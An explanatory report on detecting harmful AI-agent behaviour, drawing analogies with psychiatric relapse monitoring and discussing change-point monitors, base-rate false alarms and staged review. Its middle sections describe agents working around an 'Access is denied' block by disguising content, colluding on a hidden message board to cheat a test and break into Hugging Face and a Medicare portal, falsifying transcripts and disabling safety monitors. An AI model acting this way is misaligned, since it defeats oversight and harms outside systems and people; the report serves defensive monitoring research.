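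The constant λ controls the size of the bet. If it is 0.5, a review that mentions ambiance multiplies the wealth by 1.24, and one that doesn't multiplies it by 0.74. As long as 52% of reviews mention ambiance, the average multiplier is 0.52 × 1.24 + 0.48 × 0.74 = 1, so the bettor can expect no profit. If the share rises to 88%, as it did in the experiment, the average multiplier becomes 1.18. After 20 reviews the expected wealth would be about 27 times its starting value.

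The same calculation applies to any guess, because the game always subtracts the normal average of whatever the bettor chose to measure. Even if the bettor keeps switching between ambiance, prices and spelling, it won't profit on average while the reviews stay the same, so growing wealth is evidence that the reviews have changed.

The change may come after months of normal reviews, by which time a single bet could have lost nearly all its value. The game therefore adds one new unit of money before every observation. The total wealth M is:

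M_t = (1 + M_(t−1)) × (1 + λr_t)

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches a threshold, say 180. If nothing changes, the bets make no profit on average, so the expected wealth at the time of the alarm can't exceed the expected number of units put in, which is one per observation. Since the wealth at that moment is at least 180, the expected number of observations before a false alarm must also be at least 180. A designer can therefore set a minimum ARL0 by choosing the threshold, without assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other known distribution.

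This argument relies on the true normal average of every quality the bettor might choose, which nobody knows. Zhou and colleagues estimate these averages from a sample of normal examples, called a calibration set. They proved that the guarantee holds as the calibration set becomes very large. In their experiments, 30 examples were enough to keep ARL0 at or above its intended level, within the margin of error.

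A small calibration set can still be unrepresentative by chance. If only 13 of the 30 reviews mentioned ambiance, a bettor that kept betting on ambiance would gain about 4% per review on average even if nothing had changed. The bettor must also not have access to the calibration set, or it could find and exploit such chance imbalances. The proof also assumes that observations are independent, so a user who repeats a refused request several times could make this test unreliable too.

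The researchers built several bettors. One converts each text or image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and trains a classifier to separate recent items from older ones. Another uses a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to generate yes-or-no questions about what might have changed. A third combines the two. The researchers compared these bettors with monitors whose measurement stayed fixed.

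With the restaurant reviews, the question-based bettor was faster than every other method except a monitor that had been given the true difference between the old and new reviews, which was only slightly faster. The bettor soon produced questions about ambiance or atmosphere. A fixed monitor that measured similarity to a text about ambiance was surprisingly slow, so knowing the topic in advance was not enough. In two tests with bird photographs, the share with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64% in one, and the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95% in the other. The combined bettor was fastest both times, followed by the question-based one. For the white crowns, the language model sometimes generated a question about whether the bird had a dark crown, which works just as well because a fall in dark crowns is also a change.

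The most realistic test used an AI scribe, software that drafts doctors' clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The researchers compared drafts and doctors' edits from the 60 days before and after a known update in the rheumatology department. All the adaptive bettors detected the update much faster than the fixed monitors. This time the combined and embedding bettors were fastest, probably because the update changed the whole structure of the notes. The questions were slower but more useful to the hospital's AI team, because they showed what had changed. Doctors were restructuring the drafts and deleting unnecessary material less often. The alarm was therefore correct, but the change it detected was an improvement, according to many rheumatologists.

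These tests all compared data from before and after an abrupt change, which suits a method designed to separate old observations from new ones. They are weaker evidence of how the method performs on gradual changes, which are also a problem for control charts.

### Reading whole trajectories

A language model can also read an agent's trajectory and judge whether the agent misbehaved. In March 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it monitors its internal coding agents this way. These agents are a sensitive case because they can inspect the code behind the company's safeguards and sometimes try to alter it. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor ran on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model and received the agent's full trajectory, including its chain of thought. It checked for behaviour that went against the user's intent or broke internal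 security and compliance rules within 30 minutes of the end of a session. It gave anything suspicious a category and a severity level, then passed it to human reviewers.

In one case the agent received an "Access is denied" message and tried several ways round it. It disguised suspicious content and built a piece of code in small parts so that no single step looked obviously wrong. It then switched to a permitted approach. A monitor that scored each step separately could easily have missed this. OpenAI found that its own instructions to the agent had encouraged the behaviour. Rewriting them made such incidents less common but did not eliminate them.

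OpenAI said the system covered more than 99.9% of its internal coding traffic and had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate-severity alert, or one per 20,000 trajectories if the total was 20 million. Many of these alerts occurred because staff were testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues its own goals.

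The absence of top-level alerts is reassuring only if the monitor would have recognised such a case. It flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, and others they had not. But employees can report only what they notice, so those incidents were probably among the easier ones to detect. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code, though OpenAI said the test was easier than real use in several ways. According to IT Brief UK, the company acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real traffic.

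Another weakness is that the review happened after the session, when the agent had already acted. OpenAI hoped that faster reviews would eventually let it check actions before the agent took them. OpenAI's later *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) gives the aim as letting people intervene before an incident escalates. By then the system had four automated layers, followed by a human response. The first layer uses activation probes to look for signs of misconduct in a model's internal calculations instead of its text. The other three are a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic.

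### Judging content and detecting anomalies

Anomaly detection, in the strict sense, flags what is unusual relative to a baseline. OpenAI's reviewing model compares a trajectory with a description of misconduct rather than with earlier trajectories, so it isn't an anomaly detector in this sense. It works like a psychiatrist applying diagnostic criteria in an interview. A control chart does use a baseline, like a wristband that registers a change in sleep.

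A reviewing model can therefore flag misconduct that was already common during a chart's baseline period and ignore behaviour that is new but harmless. But it may miss misconduct that its instructions don't describe, which a chart might catch because it is new.

A reviewing model has some baseline, because it has learned from its training data what programmers usually do. This can make misconduct look ordinary, as it did when Claude Opus 4.6 judged the SWE-bench cheating that Zhong and colleagues studied. A detailed description of misconduct can correct this, but only for known methods of cheating.

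Dubey's experiments suggest that each of the two approaches can catch failures the other misses. A reviewing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught all 21 cases in which the agent had abandoned its goal, but only 18% of those in which a tool had given the agent corrupted information. On the same runs, the CUSUM monitor caught every case of corrupted information.

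## Does harmful AI behaviour give warning before the harm?

Most of the monitors described so far detect a failure after it has begun. To warn of harm, a monitor would need something like a prodrome, a change in behaviour that is more common before harm than at other times and comes early enough for someone to step in.

A change in behaviour before the harm could appear within a single run, for example when an agent can't open a file and starts looking for ways round the restriction. It could also build up over months of deployment, as tasks, users and stored notes change, or appear between versions of a model, if each round of training makes rule-breaking slightly more common. A monitor that reads each run separately would miss a slow rise over months. Comparing two model versions can't show which run will go wrong.

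### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can attack software through a particular security flaw. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access. This was an internal test with some safeguards switched off, so it is imperfect evidence about products in normal use. But few other cases have such a detailed record of what came before the harm.

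Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that could not be solved as intended. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, so some details may be wrong.

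Their investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. The account of earlier events comes from OpenAI's own technical report on the incident. The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first extracted secret data from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response at the time | Days before the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 April | An agent wrote an unexpected file to an internal software server | None known | 82 |
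| 12 May | An agent left a note on the server asking others for a missing file | None known | 60 |
| 26 May | Agents used the server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw some of the activity | 46 |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue | 14 |
| 5 July | An alert followed a server outage | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, and rebuilt it | 6 |
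| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and started a new message board | None known | 3 |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and linked the agents to the breach the next day | 8 days after |

If the breach had a prodrome, it lasted at least two months. The early signs were weak. A written request for a missing file is odd but harmless, and looks important only in hindsight. By 5 July the evidence was much stronger, because agents had taken control of a company server.

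The last stage was fast. Wijk and colleagues found that 53 agents posted 1,188 messages within three hours of the first message on the main board. On 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%.

### Noticing a signal in time

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble on three occasions before the breach but did not connect them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using a message board in late May, and the staff who responded on 27 June also came across it. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the board or understand its significance. Rebuilding the server erased the board and closed one security hole. The tests resumed on 7 July with many of the same impossible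 tasks, and agents had a new board the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. That is fair for 5 July but harder to judge for 27 June, because agents taking a hacking test can be expected to cause some suspicious network activity. The June alert's value as a warning depends on how many similar alerts were not followed by harm.

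OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at recognising this kind of behaviour. If the current system benefited from that work, judging it on this breach is like testing a classifier on its own training data. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate.

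Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. Hugging Face could see the attack but not the two months of preparation, which appeared only in OpenAI's records, so an early warning would have had to pass from OpenAI to Hugging Face.

The Australian government learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into its portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, more than a month earlier. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, dates the breach to June, while AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives 18 July. The portal held aggregate data on health spending. According to iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*, the agent reached non-public files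 as well as public ones. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported the prime minister as saying that the agent was not believed to have accessed personal information.

The delay shows that the portal's operators couldn't use a signal inside OpenAI until the company passed it on. Hollingworth reports that three other government systems may have been compromised, and an earlier notice would have let their administrators check sooner. The delay doesn't show whether the agent's earlier steps gave any warning, or how soon OpenAI noticed them.

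### What routine monitoring could catch

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. METR found 18 of them in its own tests, took 24 from public documents and received two from companies that wanted to stay anonymous. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so METR judges that routine monitoring "could catch all of them if applied".

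"Catch" here means finding the misconduct in the records, which may happen only after the harm. The list is also a biased sample, because only incidents that were caught can be reported. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more serious cases. METR's judgement also assumes that agents leave their monitors working, which developers can't rely on. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had disabled or weakened its safety monitoring.

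The Hugging Face records are not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. But OpenAI supplied these transcripts, so its statement is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries unless its monitors read a different record. The agents made little effort to disguise their chains of thought, which remained the clearest evidence of what they intended.

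### Changes over months of training and use

Some warning signs in the Hugging Face case appeared before the tests began. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, it found that agents had increasingly probed parts of their environment that they were not supposed to use, particularly when the expected tools were missing or broken. Training sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent that had to recreate a piece of software got access to the original, copied it and received full credit.

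The total rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during the same training run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A control chart of the total would not have shown this rise, so OpenAI would have had to decide in advance to chart the serious cases separately.

These trends come from a training run that OpenAI examined because the resulting model later caused trouble. If similar trends are common in runs whose models cause no incidents, they are poor warnings. Even a reliable trend would be only a risk marker, like irregular sleep in people who have recovered from depression. It could identify a model that needs closer supervision, but not the day or the run in which harm will occur.

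A model's behaviour also depends on the instructions and software around it. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, using the standard instructions and software of its coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level in the research setup. A developer who measured this tendency in one setup could therefore badly misjudge it in the other.

There is less evidence about slow drift in deployed systems. The closest parallel in the Hugging Face case is the message board, which let agents build on the work of others whose runs had ended. One agent running low on its computing budget sent its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and the new agent then assigned work to hundreds of others. A monitor that checked one run at a time would have shown only an agent reading strange notes. The build-up was easier to see on the server,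 where traffic eventually grew heavy enough to cause the outage on 4 July.

That was drift in a shared environment over about two months, with new agents constantly arriving. It does not show whether one agent working for the same customer for a year would gradually become more dangerous. The monitoring experiments don't settle this either. Chauvin and colleagues followed models for more than four months, but they tracked replies to a one-letter prompt rather than the behaviour of agents doing tasks. Dubey tested monitors only within single runs.

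### Lead time within a run

The best measurements of timing come from experiments in which researchers introduce a failure at a known step. In Dubey's example runs, the CUSUM monitor raised an alarm one step after an agent began to loop, make repeated tool errors, change its goal or use corrupted information. A separate check, which tests whether a tool's result has a form that the tool can produce, caught 46% of the corrupted-information cases. It caught 215 of those 218 detected cases within one step and flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs.

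All these alarms came after the failure had begun, so they give early warning of harm only if some steps remain before the agent does any damage.

The monitor catches many more failures when runs continue for longer after the failure begins. Dubey gave two models a long research task and set the monitor to the same false-alarm rate for both. Failed runs by a Qwen model typically lasted eight more steps after the failure began, and the monitor caught 57% of them. Failed runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash typically lasted four more steps, and the monitor caught 38%. Among runs with the same number of steps left, the monitor caught nearly equal shares of the two models' failures (56% and 53%).

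Failures outside Dubey's experiments often leave less time for detection. In AFTraj-2K, the collection of other researchers' trajectories, only 53 of 771 failed runs (7%) continued for at least nine steps after the failure began. At a setting meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, the monitor caught 51% of these longer failures. Most failed runs ended within three steps of the failure's start, and the monitor caught none of them.

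The start of a natural failure is also hard to date. Dubey cites research in which automated methods identified the step that caused a failure only 14% of the time. A lead time measured from a step identified this way would be as doubtful as one measured from a patient's memory of when an episode began.

Most of these failures are mistakes rather than misconduct. A more relevant test used ATBench, a collection of runs that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs overall. It caught 51% of those in which an agent used more privileges than it needed, but only 4% of those involving inaccurate information. The labels don't show when each run became unsafe, so they can't be used to measure lead time.

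A model's internal calculations might give earlier warning than its visible behaviour. Dubey cites a study in which probes of these calculations predicted eventual failure from the first round of a task. Developers can use such probes on their own models, but customers using a model through an API usually can't.

### Critical slowing down in agents

Neither Dubey's experiments nor the two investigations of the Hugging Face breach tested for critical slowing down, the slower recovery from disturbances that some psychiatric researchers look for before a mood episode. Researchers could test for it by interrupting an agent with a harmless tool error at regular intervals and counting the steps it takes to return to its task. If recovery slowed before the agent broke a rule, but not in runs where it broke none, that would support the theory that critical slowing down precedes harmful behaviour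 in AI agents.

The theory may not apply to deployed AI systems, because it requires a gradual loss of stability and a model's weights usually stay fixed during a run. Any gradual change would have to come from the material the agent accumulates, such as failed attempts and messages from other agents. Many runs are also too short to estimate autocorrelation reliably. Estimates are rough even with 14 observations, and many of the failed runs in Dubey's data would provide fewer.

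The Hugging Face agents ran for long enough, and their sudden move into the attack looks like a shift from one state to another. But the move followed a discovery by one agent, so it resembles the effect of a sudden shock, which need not produce any slowing beforehand.

### Gradual escalation and single actions

A complicated attack needs preparation, which leaves a trail. The Hugging Face agents had to find a way onto the internet, obtain passwords and learn how the other company's servers worked before they could do much damage. Many also recognised that they were exceeding their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra."

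The agents' circumstances also gave some warning. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents with more reasoning effort available were also more likely to join the board. A developer could watch for agents that have high reasoning effort and are stuck on a task its models have never solved.

But most agents in that position probably did nothing so serious. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000 and the tasks were spread evenly, about 4,400 would have had one of the unsolved tasks. Only about 1,200 agents used the board, so at least 70% of the agents with unsolved tasks would have stayed off it. Using the board was a much more specific sign, since about 58% of the agents that did joined the attack. However, the agents influenced one another, so this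 is closer to one observation than to 1,200 and may not apply to the next incident.

Behaviour that sometimes precedes harm can also occur without any harm following. The OpenAI coding agent that tried several ways round an "Access is denied" message eventually switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI points out that an unexpected shortcut is sometimes what a user wants. Similarly, autocorrelation rose in some patients who then had no episode.

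A single harmful action may come without earlier warning signs, like a bipolar episode that begins overnight. The agent that uploaded data to a public website to get a link for its citation did not first need to steal a password or defeat a security control. Its earlier steps could have looked like those of any other run, and the harm came from one ordinary command that suited the task. A monitor might find a sentence about the upload in the agent's chain of thought, but only moments before the command ran.

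Alerting a person would usually take too long in such a case. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. On 11 July, Hugging Face's passwords appeared on the message board 26 minutes after its secret data first leaked. An alarm triggered by the leak could easily have come too late to stop the passwords from spreading.

Instead of relying on early warning, a developer can hold an agent's action until it has been reviewed, which a psychiatrist can't do with a mood episode. OpenAI's coding product has an optional mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission before the agent carries it out. In preliminary experiments on records of the Hugging Face attack, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. The method doesn't need earlier warning signs, but the reviewer must recognise the harmful action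 when it comes up. An upload to a public website may not need special permission, so the reviewer might never see it.

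## How many alarms would be false?

A timely alarm is of little use if people ignore it because most alarms are false. Mood episodes are uncommon and serious harm by AI agents is probably much rarer, so even an accurate monitor of either could raise mostly false alarms. Psychologists call the failure to account for this rarity the base-rate fallacy.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule converts the probability of an alarm given an event (the sensitivity) into the probability of an event given an alarm (the positive predictive value). The earlier formula for positive predictive value is one version of the rule, and divides the true alarms by all alarms. Dividing them by the false alarms instead gives a simpler version, in which b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate:

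true alarms ÷ false alarms = [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [s ÷ f]

The first bracket is the odds of an event before any alarm. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an alarm is during an event than in a normal case.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can predict an agent's misconduct from the early steps of a run, gives an example in which 8 of 100 requests to a language model are malicious and a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. The detector would flag about 7 of the 8 malicious requests and about 9 of the other 92, so about 44% of its alarms would be true. If half the requests were malicious, 90% of its alarms would be true.

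For half of all alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate can be no higher than roughly the base rate, even if the monitor has 100% sensitivity. If the event occurs in 1 of every 1,000 cases, the monitor must leave at least 99.9% of normal cases unflagged.

### False alarms for mood episodes

Vazquez-Montes and colleagues tested control charts on weekly self-ratings from 146 patients. They defined a manic episode as a score of at least 10 out of 20 on a mania questionnaire and a depressive episode as at least 15 out of 27 on a depression questionnaire. They counted an alarm as true if the patient's first episode followed within four weeks. The table compares their main chart, which used the same limits for everyone, with two alternatives.

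| Chart | Manic episodes caught | Mania alarms that were true | Depressive episodes caught | Depression alarms that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared limits | 16 of 53 (30%) | 29 of 439 (7%) | 22 of 67 (33%) | 34 of 395 (9%) |
| Personal limits | 15 of 53 (28%) | 29 of 666 (4%) | 12 of 67 (18%) | 21 of 520 (4%) |
| Change since the last rating | 22 of 53 (42%) | 49 of 1,333 (4%) | 38 of 67 (57%) | 119 of 3,790 (3%) |

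The main chart raised about 14 false alarms for every true one for mania and 11 for depression. The median warning time was one week for mania and zero for depression, which means that many true alarms gave no advance notice. The chart of changes since the last rating caught more episodes, but only by raising far more alarms. Vazquez-Montes and colleagues suggest that autocorrelation may have caused some of the false alarms.

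A predictive value of 7% also has to be compared with chance. If patients were followed for 30 weeks on average, the four weeks before each manic episode would make up about 5% of all weeks, so about 5% of random alarms would be right. If the average were 60 weeks, about 2% of random alarms would be right. The main chart probably did better than chance, but the chart of weekly changes may not have.

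The BipoSense data allow a similar calculation for passive sensing. The location analysis by Guth and colleagues covered 46 episodes and 7,851 euthymic days. A monitor that just met the target of 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which none in that study did, would catch 23 of the episodes and flag about 393 of the euthymic days, or 17 for each episode caught.

This ratio compares days with episodes, because the researchers measured specificity by the day and sensitivity by the episode. The share of flagged days that are true alarms depends on how long each true alarm lasts. If the monitor flagged a single day before each of the 23 episodes, about 6% of flagged days would be true alarms. If it flagged all 14 days before each one, the share would be 45%. False alarms tend to last several days, so a psychiatrist would receive fewer than 393 separate false alerts. A study could avoid this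 ambiguity by reporting the number of separate alerts and how many of them preceded an episode.

The BipoSense patients also relapsed unusually often, averaging 1.6 episodes each during the year. For a patient who has one episode every two years, the same monitor would flag about 70 normal days for each episode it caught.

### False alarms for AI agents

No reliable figure exists for how often deployed agents cause serious harm, so this example uses invented numbers. A company runs 10 million agent trajectories, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. It therefore raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, a predictive value of 0.09%. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about 0.9 harmless trajectories per million.

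The company would struggle even to confirm that a monitor was this good. If the true false-alarm rate is f, the chance that n normal runs produce no alarm is (1 − f)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ f. To be 95% confident of a rate below 0.9 per million, the company would need about 3.3 million normal runs without a false alarm, and somebody would have to establish that those runs were normal.

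Published tests are far smaller. *PreAct-Bench* contains 1,000 short, synthetic trajectories in pairs, one ethical and one unethical, and cuts off the unethical ones before the first openly unethical step. The researchers calculated each model's predictive value at a base rate of 8%. They required a monitor to miss at most 25% of the unethical trajectories and have a predictive value of at least 70%, and no model did both. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but its predictive value was 35%. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters came closest, missing 27% with a predictive value of 89%.

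The researchers had no figure for misconduct by agents, so they used 8%, an estimate of the share of user requests that are malicious. At a base rate of 0.1%, the Qwen model's predictive value would fall to about 9% and Gemma's to 0.6%. GPT-5.4 had a predictive value of 100% because it flagged none of the 500 ethical trajectories, but it missed 31% of the unethical ones. Its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would make about nine in ten of its alarms false at a base rate of 0.1%.

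### Test sets with too many attacks

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of programs that look for signs of hijacking in an agent's records. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

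The researchers then tested several detectors themselves. One used counts of the tools an agent had called and simple measures such as the length of the run. On AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic trajectories, it had an AUC of 0.879. With attacks making up about half of the test cases, about 80% of its alarms were true. If attacks made up 2% of cases, 7.6% of its alarms would be true, or 12 false alarms for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of cases, 0.4% of its alarms would be true.

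The share of alarms that are false depends on the kind of normal case as well as the number. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that resemble attacks. The detector flagged 39% of these but only 12% of ordinary harmless runs. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of its alarms would be real attacks if all the normal runs were ordinary, and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. Clinical studies that leave out difficult cases, as the ring study by Halabi and colleagues did, can understate false alarms for the same reason.

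Another detector, which read the full text of each run, had an AUC of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 normal test runs, but it had learned quirks of how the synthetic data were written. The word "2026", for example, appeared in 74% of harmless training runs and only 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs, the same detector's AUC was 0.52, little better than guessing. None of the other detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance there.

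Abbasi and colleagues had more success with AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta for having a language model judge whether each action serves the user's request. With a Llama model, it had an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo but flagged 17% of the harmless runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, only 9.6% of its alarms would be correct. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. A developer therefore can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on one set of agents applies to another. When the researchers hid all the tool names from their first detector, its false-alarm rate rose from 19% to 66%.

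### Staged review

Passing each alarm to a second, more careful check can remove false alarms. In the invented example, the first monitor flags about 10,009 of 10 million runs. About one in 1,100 of the flagged runs is harmful, compared with one in a million of all runs, so a larger share of the second check's alarms will be real. If the second check catches 90% of harmful runs and flags 1% of normal ones, about 8 harmful runs and 100 normal ones remain. The predictive value rises from 0.09% to about 7.5%, though the company now catches 81% of harmful runs instead of 90%. A third check as good as the second would leave about 7 harmful runs and 1 normal one.

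These gains require the checks to make their mistakes independently. The second check receives only runs that the first monitor flagged. It may flag 1% of normal runs in general but a larger share of these, because a harmless command that resembles an attack may well trigger both. The table shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit, assuming that the second check still catches 90% of the harmful runs it receives.

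| Share of the first monitor's false alarms that the second check repeats | False alarms left | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 100 | 7.5% |
| 7.7% | 770 | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.16% |

The middle row uses a figure from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. When errors are rare, a much weaker correlation can increase shared errors by a larger factor. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.16 between the two checks' false alarms is enough to produce the bottom row.

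Adding more judges gives diminishing returns. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this many independent judges:

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten smaller judges with a correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Kohli (2026) found an even larger loss in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Neither study tested judges of agent misconduct, but a company that uses several language models to review alarms could easily have the same problem.

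Using models from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, leading models' errors were about as strongly correlated across providers as within the same provider. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open-weight models was only 0.07, so a smaller model could be a useful second reviewer if it is accurate enough. A different kind of check, such as a log of which files left the computer, may be even more independent.

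Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The first stage is a probe of the model's internal calculations, which needs little computing power and monitors every exchange. The second is a separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of requests, or 5,000 in every 10 million, while adding 3.5% to computing costs. Some of those refusals may have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of requests wrongly refused.

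The total number of alarms isn't enough to work out how many are false. For example, IT Brief UK reported that many of the moderate alerts from OpenAI's monitor came from deliberate tests.

If reviewers can read only a fixed number of cases, the first stage should put the most suspicious ones at the top. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested this on agents that claimed to have finished a task when they had not. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many of these false claims as the best language-model judge for the same amount of human review. The researchers recommend using such classifiers to choose cases for review. When more is at stake, they recommend checking directly whether the task was done.

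A clinic could send a short questionnaire after each sensor alarm and make a phone call only if the answers suggest an episode. Suppose the questionnaire confirms 80% of true alarms and 10% of false ones. If each flagged day in the BipoSense calculation counts as one alarm, about 18 true alarms and 39 false ones would remain. About a third of the phone calls would be justified, but the system would catch only 40% of episodes. The questionnaire would also work less well for mania, because patients with poor insight may report that nothing is wrong. A relative or clinician might be a better second check for them.

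### Pooling evidence over time

A monitor can also wait for more evidence before raising an alarm. Under Bayes' rule, independent observations multiply the odds. BipoSense recorded 599 days in the two weeks before episodes and 7,851 euthymic days, so the odds that a given day falls before an episode are about 1 to 13. If short nights were three times as common before episodes, one short night would raise the odds to about 1 to 4, and three in a row would raise them to about 2 to 1 if the nights were independent. Nearby nights are correlated, so three short ones would be weaker evidence.

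For the invented AI company, the starting odds are one to a million. If each suspicious step doubled the odds, it would take 20 independent steps to make harm as likely as not. A long attack might include that many, but an agent can publish a private file with one command.

Repeated checking can cause false alarms. A monitor that tests each step separately, with a 5% false-alarm rate per step, would flag 64% of normal 20-step runs. In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) instead control the false-alarm rate for the whole run. Their method takes scores from any program that rates an agent's steps and estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. Like Dubey, they set the alarm threshold so that few successful runs would ever cross it.

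A lower limit on false alarms requires more successful runs to set the alarm threshold. For 95% confidence that no more than 5% of future successful runs will set off an alarm, Sadhuka and colleagues' formula requires at least 59 runs, and for a limit of 0.1% it requires about 3,000. The guarantee assumes that future runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. In tests on six datasets, the method controlled false alarms better than the alternatives and caught more failures, but those failures were wrong answers, not harmful actions.

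### Monitoring high-risk cases only

If few alarms are true, doubling the base rate roughly doubles the predictive value. A clinic could raise the base rate by monitoring only patients who relapse often, as BipoSense did, or by monitoring patients only during periods of higher risk.

AI developers could concentrate on agents that have access to sensitive systems or are stuck. In the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, the 22% of tasks that had never been solved made up 93% of the tasks on the agents' message board. Suppose the invented company could find a similar 22% of its runs that contained 93% of the harmful ones. Used only on those runs, the same monitor would raise about 8 true alarms and 2,200 false ones. Its predictive value would quadruple, but only to 0.4%, and it would miss any harm in the other 78% of runs.

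Widening the target also raises the base rate. If the company looked for any serious breach of its rules, and one run in 10,000 contained one, the same monitor's predictive value would be about 8%. But when Vazquez-Montes and colleagues lowered their cutoffs to include milder episodes, the share of alarms that were true did not improve, although the charts caught slightly more of the episodes.

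## What do errors cost, and has acting on alarms helped?

Even an accurate monitor is of little use if nobody can act on what it detects. If a true alarm lets somebody prevent serious harm, and false alarms cause little harm or extra work, a monitor can be worth using even when most of its alarms are false.

### When to act on an alarm

Suppose an alarm has a probability p of being true. Let B be the net benefit of acting on a true alarm, compared with ignoring it, and C the cost of acting on a false one. On average, acting gains pB and loses (1 − p)C, so it is worthwhile when:

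p > C ÷ (B + C)

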